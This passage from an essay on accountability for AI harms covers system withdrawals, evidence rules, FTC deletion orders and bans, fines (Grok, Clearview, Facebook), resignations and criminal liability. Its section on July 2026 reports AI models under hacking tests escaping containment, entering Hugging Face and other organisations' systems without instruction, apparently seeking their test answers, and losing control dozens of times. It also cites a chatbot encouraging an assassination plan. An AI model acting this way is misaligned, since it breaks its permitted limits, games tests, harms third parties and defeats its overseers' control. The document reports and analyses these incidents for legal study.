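Once a system is withdrawn, journalists and politicians have less reason to ask about it, though they don't always lose interest. After the exam reversal, MPs pressed Ofqual on whether it or the education ministry had made the main decisions, and the Office for Statistics Regulation published a long review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. The review found that officials had checked the grades mostly in aggregate and had looked at few individual results before releasing them. But that scandal affected families all over the country, and few AI harms attract so much attention.

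A withdrawal can also remove evidence. If the company replaced the sepsis model immediately, the patient's expert could no longer enter the test results from that night and reproduce the low score. The company can avoid this by keeping a copy of the old version and its logs where investigators can access them.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes an American state that used an algorithm to set people's hours of care. A lawsuit forced the state to disclose how the algorithm worked, and the disclosure showed that it assigned too few hours and did not account for certain conditions. If the state had quietly dropped the algorithm at the first complaint, these flaws might never have come out. The state lost in court and adopted another tool in 2019.

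The system that replaces a withdrawn one may well be better, but critics have to start testing again. Sometimes little changes except the name. *The Fall of an Algorithm* reports that PredPol, a maker of crime-prediction software, renamed itself Geolitica one month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product. The company also replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing".

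### Why a safety fix is not a confession

A company might keep a dangerous system running because it fears that a jury would treat a withdrawal as an admission of guilt. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in American federal courts, is meant to remove that fear. Under the rule, nobody can use a measure taken after an injury, which would have made the injury less likely, as evidence of negligence, culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. So if the sepsis company added an on-screen warning a week after the patient's injury, the patient could not cite the warning to prove that the old screen was defective.

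The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first is that people also improve things after accidents that were nobody's fault. An English judge said in 1869 that the law should not assume that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The committee did not think this reason was enough by itself, because a fix can still be some evidence of fault. It gave more weight to the second reason, that the law should encourage people to make things safer, or at least not discourage them.

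The rule still lets a plaintiff use the fix for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. If the sepsis company told the court that no warning was technically possible, the patient could produce the warning it added a week later. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury, so a fix the company made the month before would be admissible. Nor does it exclude evidence of what the company knew, so the patient could still show the jury the page of the manual that mentions missing results.

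After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI lowered its threshold for calling the police, which looks like a measure of this kind. The families probably cannot use the new threshold to prove that the old one was negligent, but they can use what employees said about the account at the time.

It is hard to know how much the rule improves safety, because many companies would fix a known danger anyway to avoid more injuries and larger claims. The rule may also encourage companies to say as little as possible about why they withdrew a system, because courts differ over what counts as a measure and might not protect a frank explanation. The Texas Rules of Evidence specifically allow a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to be used against it, which helps injured customers but gives the manufacturer's lawyers a reason to word the notice vaguely.

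### Deletion orders and bans

Regulators can force a company to withdraw a system. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models they built with data they should not have used. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

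Deleting only the photos would have left the company with most of what it had gained. The app had closed by then, but the company was selling face recognition to businesses under the name Paravision, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that taking data unlawfully may be cheaper than licensing it if a company can delete the data and keep the model.

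Outsiders can rarely confirm that a company has deleted a model. Anyone with access to the model can copy it quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that deletion orders therefore depend on the company's sworn statement that it has complied. Deletion can also destroy evidence that people harmed by the model might need, unless the regulator secures a copy first.

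In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, without the users' knowledge. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group in March 2026. In April, nearly 12 years after the photos were shared, Clarifai certified that it had deleted them and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The settlement included no financial penalty, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The deletion should stop further use of the photos, but it cannot undo any benefit Clarifai had already gained from them.

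The FTC can also ban a company from using a technology. From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. In its complaint, the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff acting on them followed customers, searched them, called the police or accused them of theft in front of their families. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

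A settlement announced in December 2023 barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and pointed out that it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, VentureBeat reported. The ban therefore ended no ongoing harm, but it did prevent Rite Aid from resuming the practice. It also showed that a company can still be held accountable for a system it has already withdrawn. Rite Aid then went out of business, closing its last stores in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). The terms the FTC announced included no payment to the customers whom staff had wrongly accused.

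### Stopping first, and what it costs

When a system is still hurting people, there is a strong case for stopping it first. International law treats ending a wrong as a separate duty from repairing it, and a company can fulfil that duty without knowing who was to blame. An inquiry into the sepsis model might take a year, but the hospital could switch the model off immediately. A mistaken pause is also usually easier to put right than another injury. The Rite Aid settlement applied a version of this principle by requiring the company to stop using any similar technology whose risks it could not control.

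However, people may depend on the system. If the sepsis model catches 20 cases a month that staff would have missed, and misses one because of a late test, switching it off would protect one patient a month and endanger 20. Whether a withdrawal helps depends on what replaces the system. The exam boards were lucky to have teachers' grades ready. Even so, Times Higher Education's *U-turn on A-level grades leaves university admissions in disarray* describes the trouble the switch caused universities, which had already accepted more than 190,000 school-leavers for their first-choice courses.

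Reversing every past decision can also cause harm. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a court cancels every decision made by a flawed AI system that handles benefit claims. Millions of people could be left waiting for new decisions, including many whom the flaw had never affected. The paper suggests that a court could instead send the matter back to the agency and leave the decisions in force in the meantime, unless the system had consistently refused benefits to people who were entitled to them.

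A withdrawal may also put others off useful technology. The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would avoid statistical models after 2020 for fear of another backlash. When exams were cancelled again in 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The choice was popular, but teachers' predictions also contain errors.

The hospital may be able to leave the model on but hide the score whenever a blood test is missing. This would stop the known error and keep the warnings that help other patients. If the engineers cannot be confident that this error is the model's only flaw, the hospital should switch the model off and have nurses check feverish patients more often until somebody has tested it properly.

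## Fines

A company may leave a known flaw in its system because fixing it costs money. In the hospital case, adding a warning to the screen might have taken a few weeks and delayed the launch. A fine is supposed to make leaving the flaw more expensive than fixing it.

### When a fine deters

The usual model comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that offenders weigh what they might gain against what they might lose. Call the company's gain from breaking a rule g, the chance that a regulator penalises it p, and the fine F. On average the company loses pF per violation, so the fine deters it only if

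pF > g.

Suppose a company saves $10 million by skipping safety tests and has a one in ten chance of being fined. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter the company. If the law caps fines at $1 million, the company loses at most $100,000 on average, so fines deter only violations that gain it less than that, which is less than many AI engineers earn in a year.

Raising p, the chance of a penalty, works as well as raising the fine F. If p were one in two, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough. But to impose a penalty, the regulator has to detect the violation, prove it, win any appeal and collect the money. If each of these four steps has a 60% chance of success, p is only about 13%.

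Delay also weakens a fine. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money, it can cover a $100 million fine due in six years by setting aside about $63 million today, unless the regulator adds interest.

### What the laws allow

The EU's AI Act ties its largest fines to a company's worldwide annual turnover, while American states have mostly chosen fixed amounts.

| Law | What it penalises | Maximum fine | Start |
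|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | February 2025 for the first eight bans, with fines from August 2025; 2 December 2026 for "nudification" |
| EU AI Act | Breaches of most other duties, such as marking AI output or making high-risk systems safe | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older systems; December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems |
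| EU AI Act | Breaches by developers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, or to report a serious incident | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar failures | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

Under the AI Act, the higher of the two figures normally applies, but small companies get the lower one. The nudification ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, introduced the ban and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The sepsis model would probably count as high-risk because it is medical software, so the EU could not fine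 its developer under those rules until August 2028.

The two approaches produce very different fines for a large company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, while a fine of 7% of annual turnover would equal more than 25 days of revenue. California and New York apply their penalties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue.

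Still, the state fines may be large enough to deter some of the violations they cover. Anyone can see that a company has not published a safety framework, so the chance of being caught is close to one, and writing the document probably costs less than $1 million. But a $1 million fine will hardly deter a company from hiding a serious incident if reporting it would delay a profitable launch and outsiders are unlikely to find out.

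Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. These audits should make hidden violations easier to find.

### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress real people in photographs. Elon Musk's company SpaceX now owns both X and Grok's developer, xAI. Users made millions of these images, mostly of women and girls, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that at least 23,000 were child sexual abuse images.

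Almost a year later, regulators in Canada, Britain and the EU had investigated X but had not fined it over the images.

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, reached a conclusion first, finding in June that X and xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). But Dufresne has no power to fine companies or give them orders. He asked X and xAI to suspend the tool until it was safe, and they refused. "I can't force them to do it," he said (insauga, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). The companies did add safeguards and promise quarterly reports and independent audits. Bovens would probably say that they are volunteering much of this information, because the commissioner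 cannot punish them if they stop.

Unlike Dufresne, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw their services. Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January. By 14 October it had narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), but had not issued the provisional notice required before a fine. The law keeps xAI, which developed Grok, outside the investigation, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026), so Ofcom can pursue only the platform that runs the chatbot. In early February, shortly after X announced new curbs on Grok, Reuters found that it still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented,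 a finding cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The EU opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Vergnolle points out that X had produced three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The case was still open in early December.

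EU proceedings can take years. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements, some with AI-generated celebrities, and came more than two and a half years after the Commission opened proceedings. Meta can now examine the file and reply before the Commission decides on a fine. These steps protect companies from unfair penalties, but they also make the people depicted wait longer for a decision.

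Vergnolle doubts that the new nudification ban is better than vigorous enforcement of the existing rules. In Becker's terms, the ban raises the maximum fine (F) for a company like X only from 6% of turnover to 7%. It may have a larger effect on the probability of punishment (p), because showing that a system undresses people without their consent is easier than showing that a platform's risk assessment was inadequate, and because the ban also applies to developers and small apps. It does not cover the images that users made last winter, before it existed.

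### Fines that companies don't pay

The American company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service for the police. Between 2022 and 2024, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total for doing this without people's consent or another legal basis. Clearview has no office in the EU and argued that European law did not apply to it. Its chief lawyer called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

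The French authority had also ordered Clearview to stop collecting photographs of people in France and to delete those it had, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, and in 2023 the authority charged it a further €5.2 million. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company, arguing that European regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. The fines may have helped keep Clearview out of the European market, but they seem to have done little for Europeans whose faces were already in its database.

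Companies with large European offices are easier to reach, but even they may take years to pay. Ireland's Data Protection Commission regulates many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, so companies may still pay much of the rest. The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google €403 million for its use of location data, ending an investigation begun in 2020. The same law and regulator cover much of what AI companies do with personal data, though Google's case did not involve generative AI.

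### Facebook's $5 billion

In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, then by far the largest privacy penalty anywhere. The company had promised in 2012 not to mislead users about who could see their data. The FTC alleged that Facebook broke that promise, notably by letting apps collect data about users' friends. This practice had allowed Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to obtain information on tens of millions of people. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had misled users about its face recognition.

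The fine was about 9% of Facebook's revenue in 2018, a larger share than the AI Act allows. Yet the company's share price rose slightly when newspapers reported the settlement. Investors had expected a fine of roughly that size and may have been relieved that Facebook could keep its business model. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that Facebook might have gained more from its violations than it was paying. If so, the fine would not have deterred Facebook even if the company had been certain it would be fined.

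The settlement also required Facebook to set up a privacy committee on its board, accept an outside assessor and review the privacy risks of new products. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and could face personal penalties for a false certification. These duties last for 20 years, so they may matter more than the fine. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully, which Meta denied.

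### Who gets the money

The $5 billion went to the US Treasury, and other fines normally go to the government too. If a regulator fined the sepsis company $50 million, the patient would still have to pay for dialysis or sue.

A fine might make it harder for victims to get compensation. A large company can afford to pay both, but a small developer that has just paid a regulator may have nothing left when a victim's claim reaches court. Legislators could avoid this by giving victims' claims priority over fines or by directing fines into a compensation fund.

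A fine may still give the patient satisfaction, as the UN General Assembly uses the term, especially if the regulator publishes findings that explain what happened. But many companies settle without admitting anything, and the public then learns little more than the amount of the fine.

### When a fine becomes a price

Fines can also backfire. *A Fine Is a Price*, by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. For four weeks the researchers only counted the late parents. Then six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

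The number of late parents roughly doubled over the next few weeks in the centres with the fine and stayed about the same in the others. When the six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, lateness did not fall back.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for it. Or they may not have known what the centre would do to persistent latecomers, and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild.

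The second explanation also applies fairly well to companies. A developer that doesn't know how a government would react to a concealed incident might be cautious. Once a law caps the fine at $1 million, the developer's lawyers can estimate the risk in dollars.

The first is harder to apply because a company doesn't feel guilt, though its employees do, and they often argue about what to release. An engineer who says "this will hurt people" may find it harder to win the argument if a colleague can reply that the fine is already in the budget. This is a guess about how companies work, and the experiment offers no evidence for it.

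The fine in Haifa was also tiny and almost certain, whereas fines on AI companies are usually large and unlikely. The parents' behaviour doesn't contradict Becker if guilt counts as a deterrent, since the centres had replaced strong guilt with a $3 fine. A fine of 500 shekels would presumably have made parents arrive on time. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against small fines than against fines in general.

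### Making fines work better

Basing fines on turnover stops large companies from treating them as negligible, but turnover measures a company's size, not what it gained from the violation. A start-up with almost no revenue can release a model that causes great harm. The AI Act's fixed amounts are meant partly for such cases, although the lower cap on fines for small companies weakens them.

Daily fines suit ongoing violations. Suppose a feature earns a company $200,000 a day and a regulator has ordered its removal. Because the regulator is watching, the probability of detection, p, is close to one, and a fine of $250,000 a day should be enough to make the company comply. This works only if the regulator can collect the fines, as the Clearview case shows.

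A regulator can also order changes when it imposes a fine. In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million, partly because the blue checkmarks on its accounts could mislead users and expose them to scams. This was the first fine under the Digital Services Act, and it did not concern Grok. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is asking a court to annul the fine, with the support of the US government. In July 2026 the EU accepted measures that X had proposed to correct the violations, according to *Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (Satellifacts, 2026). Users may therefore benefit from the decision even if X never pays the fine.

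Companies may fear bad publicity more than the fine itself. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British financial firms in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). They found that when a regulator announced a penalty, the firm's market value fell by the amount of the fine plus, on average, nearly nine times that amount in reputational losses. Firms suffered these additional losses only when they had wronged their own customers or investors, not when they had harmed other people.

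That is bad for many victims of AI. The women in the Grok images were often not the people using the tool. Dupré reports that Musk praised a spike in X's user growth while the images were spreading. Oregon and Virginia, which sued SpaceX in November, allege that weak safeguards were a deliberate way to attract users. No court has tested this claim, but if the states are right, the publicity may have increased g.

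Fines can also be too high. In *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell explain that a fine on useful activity should roughly equal the harm divided by the chance of a penalty. If a flaw does $2 million of harm and the chance of a penalty is 10%, the fine should be about $20 million. A much higher fine could lead a company to drop a product that does more good than harm. The sepsis company earns only a licence fee for the 20 patients a month its model might save, so the threat of a huge fine over the one it misses could drive it out of the market. This concern barely applies to a tool that digitally undresses children, because withdrawing it loses nothing of value.

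Heavy fines may also discourage companies from reporting their mistakes, and regulators depend on those reports. The penalty for concealing a mistake therefore has to be larger than the penalty for making it. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, which it has since introduced, and only £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information. A company that expected its answers to prove a £700,000 violation might decide to risk the smaller fine and not reply.

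Becker's model also assumes that whoever decides to break the rule will bear the fine. In a company, the shareholders bear it, perhaps six years later, after the manager who skipped the tests has collected a bonus and left. The Dutch authority saw this problem in Clearview's case, and when it fined the company in 2024, it said it was examining whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

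## Resignation and criminal charges

Resignations and criminal charges are uncommon among the incidents in the AIAAIC repository. They affect a particular person, whereas a fine on a company mostly affects its shareholders.

### What a resignation is for

People who call for a resignation may want somebody to accept the responsibility that comes with an office. In many parliamentary systems, a minister answers for everything the department does, including mistakes by officials the minister has never met. A minister can resign for this reason without admitting personal fault. This kind of resignation suits cases of AI harm unusually well, because somebody can accept responsibility even when nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

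They may also want to remove a person who failed, which helps only if that person was a large part of the problem. Or they may hope a new leader will restore trust, since a successor usually finds it easier to admit the organisation's mistakes.

If the hospital's chief executive resigned over the sepsis case, the patient might feel that the hospital had finally taken the injury seriously. But the patient would still need dialysis, and the model would keep running unless the next chief executive switched it off.

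### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The largest case so far is the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which pays these benefits, used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. An official then checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International studied the system in 2021 and found that one risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the official received no explanation of the score.

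Most of the harm came from how the authority treated parents after a check. It treated the benefit as all or nothing, so a parent who had forgotten a signature might have to repay everything, often tens of thousands of euros. The courts accepted this reading of the law until 2019. The authority also labelled many parents as fraudsters and refused them payment plans. Many victims came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, so the model was only one cause of the scandal.

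In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte said ministers had to accept responsibility together because the whole system had failed.

The resignation was a clear acceptance of responsibility, but it removed few of the people responsible. An election was due in two months anyway, and most ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party won the election, and he formed another government in January 2022. The consequences lasted longer for two politicians. Eric Wiebes, who had once been the junior minister in charge of the tax authority, left the government immediately. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, had given up the leadership of the Labour Party the day before.

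The government had already promised €30,000 to each wronged parent in December, about three weeks before it resigned, so the resignation did not win the parents this compensation either. Officials then took years to work out who qualified. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and officials had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The government also created payments of €2,000 to €10,000 for the victims' children. Parents who had lost more than €30,000 had to apply separately for the rest, and thousands were still waiting more than four years after the resignation.

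The parents needed officials who could decide their cases quickly, and a change of ministers did not provide such officials. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state.

### Two other departures

In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging, which Cruise denied.

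Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. He had told staff that he took responsibility for the company's situation, but his public resignation message did not mention the crash. A law firm that Cruise had hired later blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 to avoid prosecution.

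Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police in England, retired in January 2026. His force had supported a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attending a match in Birmingham. Its evidence mentioned an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. Guildford told MPs that the mistake came from an ordinary web search, but later corrected himself, saying that Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot had produced it. The police inspectorate found several other errors and concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a decision it already favoured. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford. He retired two days later, saying that the political and media attention was harming the force's work.

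An AI error started the trouble for both men, but what their organisations told the authorities afterwards seems to have contributed at least as much to the loss of their jobs.

### What a departure does to an inquiry

A departure can end an inquiry early. The Dutch cabinet resigned before parliament had debated the committee's report, so ministers avoided a vote of confidence on it. Guildford retired before the local police commissioner, the only person who could dismiss him, could question him at a planned public meeting. After someone leaves, the public may feel that the matter is closed, and the successor can truthfully say that the events happened before they took over.

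A resignation can also make an inquiry easier, because the organisation no longer has to protect its leader. Cruise published the law firm's critical report two months after Vogt left. The Dutch parliament held a second, broader inquiry into how the state had fought fraud, and published the results in 2024.

A resignation provides much more accountability if the person who leaves still has to answer questions. In England, a police officer can face proceedings for gross misconduct even after retiring. Few companies have a similar rule, but a board could make a departing executive's payout depend on cooperation with investigators.

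### A guilty act and a guilty mind

Most crimes have two elements, a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that criminal punishment can be severe, so the law mostly reserves it for people who act deliberately. Some offences require only a less blameworthy state of mind. The usual states of mind, from most to least blameworthy, are roughly as follows.

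| State of mind | What it means | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person wanted the result | An engineer wanted patients to come to harm |
| Knowledge | The person was aware of the facts that made the act criminal | An engineer knew the score was false and told the ward it was correct |
| Recklessness | The person saw an unreasonable risk and took it | An engineer realised that a missing result could hide sepsis and released the software anyway |
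| Criminal negligence | The person fell far below a reasonable standard of care, aware of the risk or not | The hospital's managers never thought of testing the model |

Nobody in the hospital case intended harm. A prosecutor might consider whether the engineers were reckless, but they put a warning in the manual, and a jury could see that as an attempt to deal with the risk.

A guilty mind is easy to find when a person uses AI to commit a crime, but much harder to find when an AI system chooses the act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot he was an assassin planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It replied "I'm impressed" and later assured him he could do it. Police arrested Chail, armed with a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.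 A person who had written those messages could probably have been tried as an accessory, but the law treats a chatbot as software, which cannot have a guilty mind.

The Dutch scandal seriously harmed thousands of families, but in January 2021, shortly before the cabinet resigned, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. They saw no sign that individual officials had committed a crime, and Dutch law gives the state itself wide immunity.

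### The intrusions of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the models had gained access to five customer datasets, and its investigation suggested they were looking for the answers to their test.

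Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that several Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Meta reported a similar intrusion.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating such incidents as the same, because different failures of control caused them. Those differences could matter a great deal in a criminal case. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test. Anthropic attributed its incidents to a configuration error that left the models connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. A prosecutor would probably find it easier to argue that OpenAI had a guilty mind, because it reduced the safeguards deliberately.

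### Intent under American law

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The case would be straightforward if an OpenAI employee had personally broken into Hugging Face. But OpenAI's employees meant to keep the models inside the test, and no court has yet decided how to determine intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

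Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use another part of the Act, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that testing a highly capable model's hacking skills while its safeguards are off and it has some connection to the outside world could count as reckless.

This argument has a weakness, because the recklessness standard applies only to the damage. A prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access, and a person can run a badly contained test without intending a break-in.

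Cohen and colleagues also cite the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released it in 1988. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although he had not directed the program after releasing it and had not meant to cause the damage.

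The Morris case shows that a person can be guilty of hacking without choosing each target or wanting the harm. The court held that prosecutors had to prove Morris intended the access, but not the damage. He plainly intended the access, because he wrote his program to enter other people's computers. A closer parallel to the OpenAI case would be a student who built a worm to study in a locked laboratory and let it escape.

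A prosecutor might have more success with wilful blindness, the rule that people cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding facts that would show they were breaking the law. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers three situations. If a user orders an agent to hack, the agent is the user's tool. If the user gives a vague instruction, liability depends on whether the user could foresee the intrusion clearly enough to count as knowingly taking part. If neither the developer nor the user could have anticipated it, criminal intent is very hard to prove, unless somebody had ignored earlier warnings or switched off safety controls. Even then, a court might not accept wilful blindness as proof that someone intended the access, because it is a way of proving knowledge.

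It is also unclear who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent does it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered Perplexity's AI agent, which shopped on Amazon for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed against Perplexity because the user, not the company, had accessed Amazon's computers. That ruling may protect developers whose customers give the instructions. It would help OpenAI less, because OpenAI set its models the task itself. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the models to visit Hugging Face, while Perplexity's users did want the agent to visit Amazon.

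### The British position

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would raise much the same difficulty. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that this intention seems to be missing, and that the Act may not cover someone who recklessly or negligently releases a system that then causes harm.

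The Act mentions recklessness in a separate offence of impairing a computer. But that offence applies only if the person knew their conduct was unauthorised, so it would not easily cover a company that did not know what its models were doing.

Mishcon de Reya also points out that after so much publicity about Hugging Face, the next company whose models escape from a test will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Evidence that the company could have foreseen the escape would help a prosecutor prove recklessness or negligence, but would not by itself prove intention.

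### What authorities and victims did next

Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to Above the Law, a legal news site. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he had no plans to sue OpenAI, although he worried about cyberattacks by agents whose creators are not accountable (Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*).

In early August, 15 US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence (MLex, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law. Delaware did the same, a year after approving the company's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report. He sent the company 16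 questions (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*).

At the end of September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the company had broken the state's anti-hacking law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorised access, and is not seeking damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Its complaint relies partly on AB 316, which stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

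California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

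None of these actions is a prosecution. Civil law is easier to use because California can ask a judge to stop a dangerous practice without proving that anybody intended an intrusion. The penalties may be small. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. A court might count many more violations, for example by including misleading statements to customers. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change how it tests models could cost the company far more than the penalties.

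Whether the signs were "ignored" or "missed" could decide any future criminal case, though California has not yet had to prove either. An employee who saw the signs and carried on may have been reckless, but a company that failed to notice them was at most negligent, which is not enough under the CFAA.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, prosecutors had to choose between charging the company and charging an individual. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Investigators found that Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on a phone.

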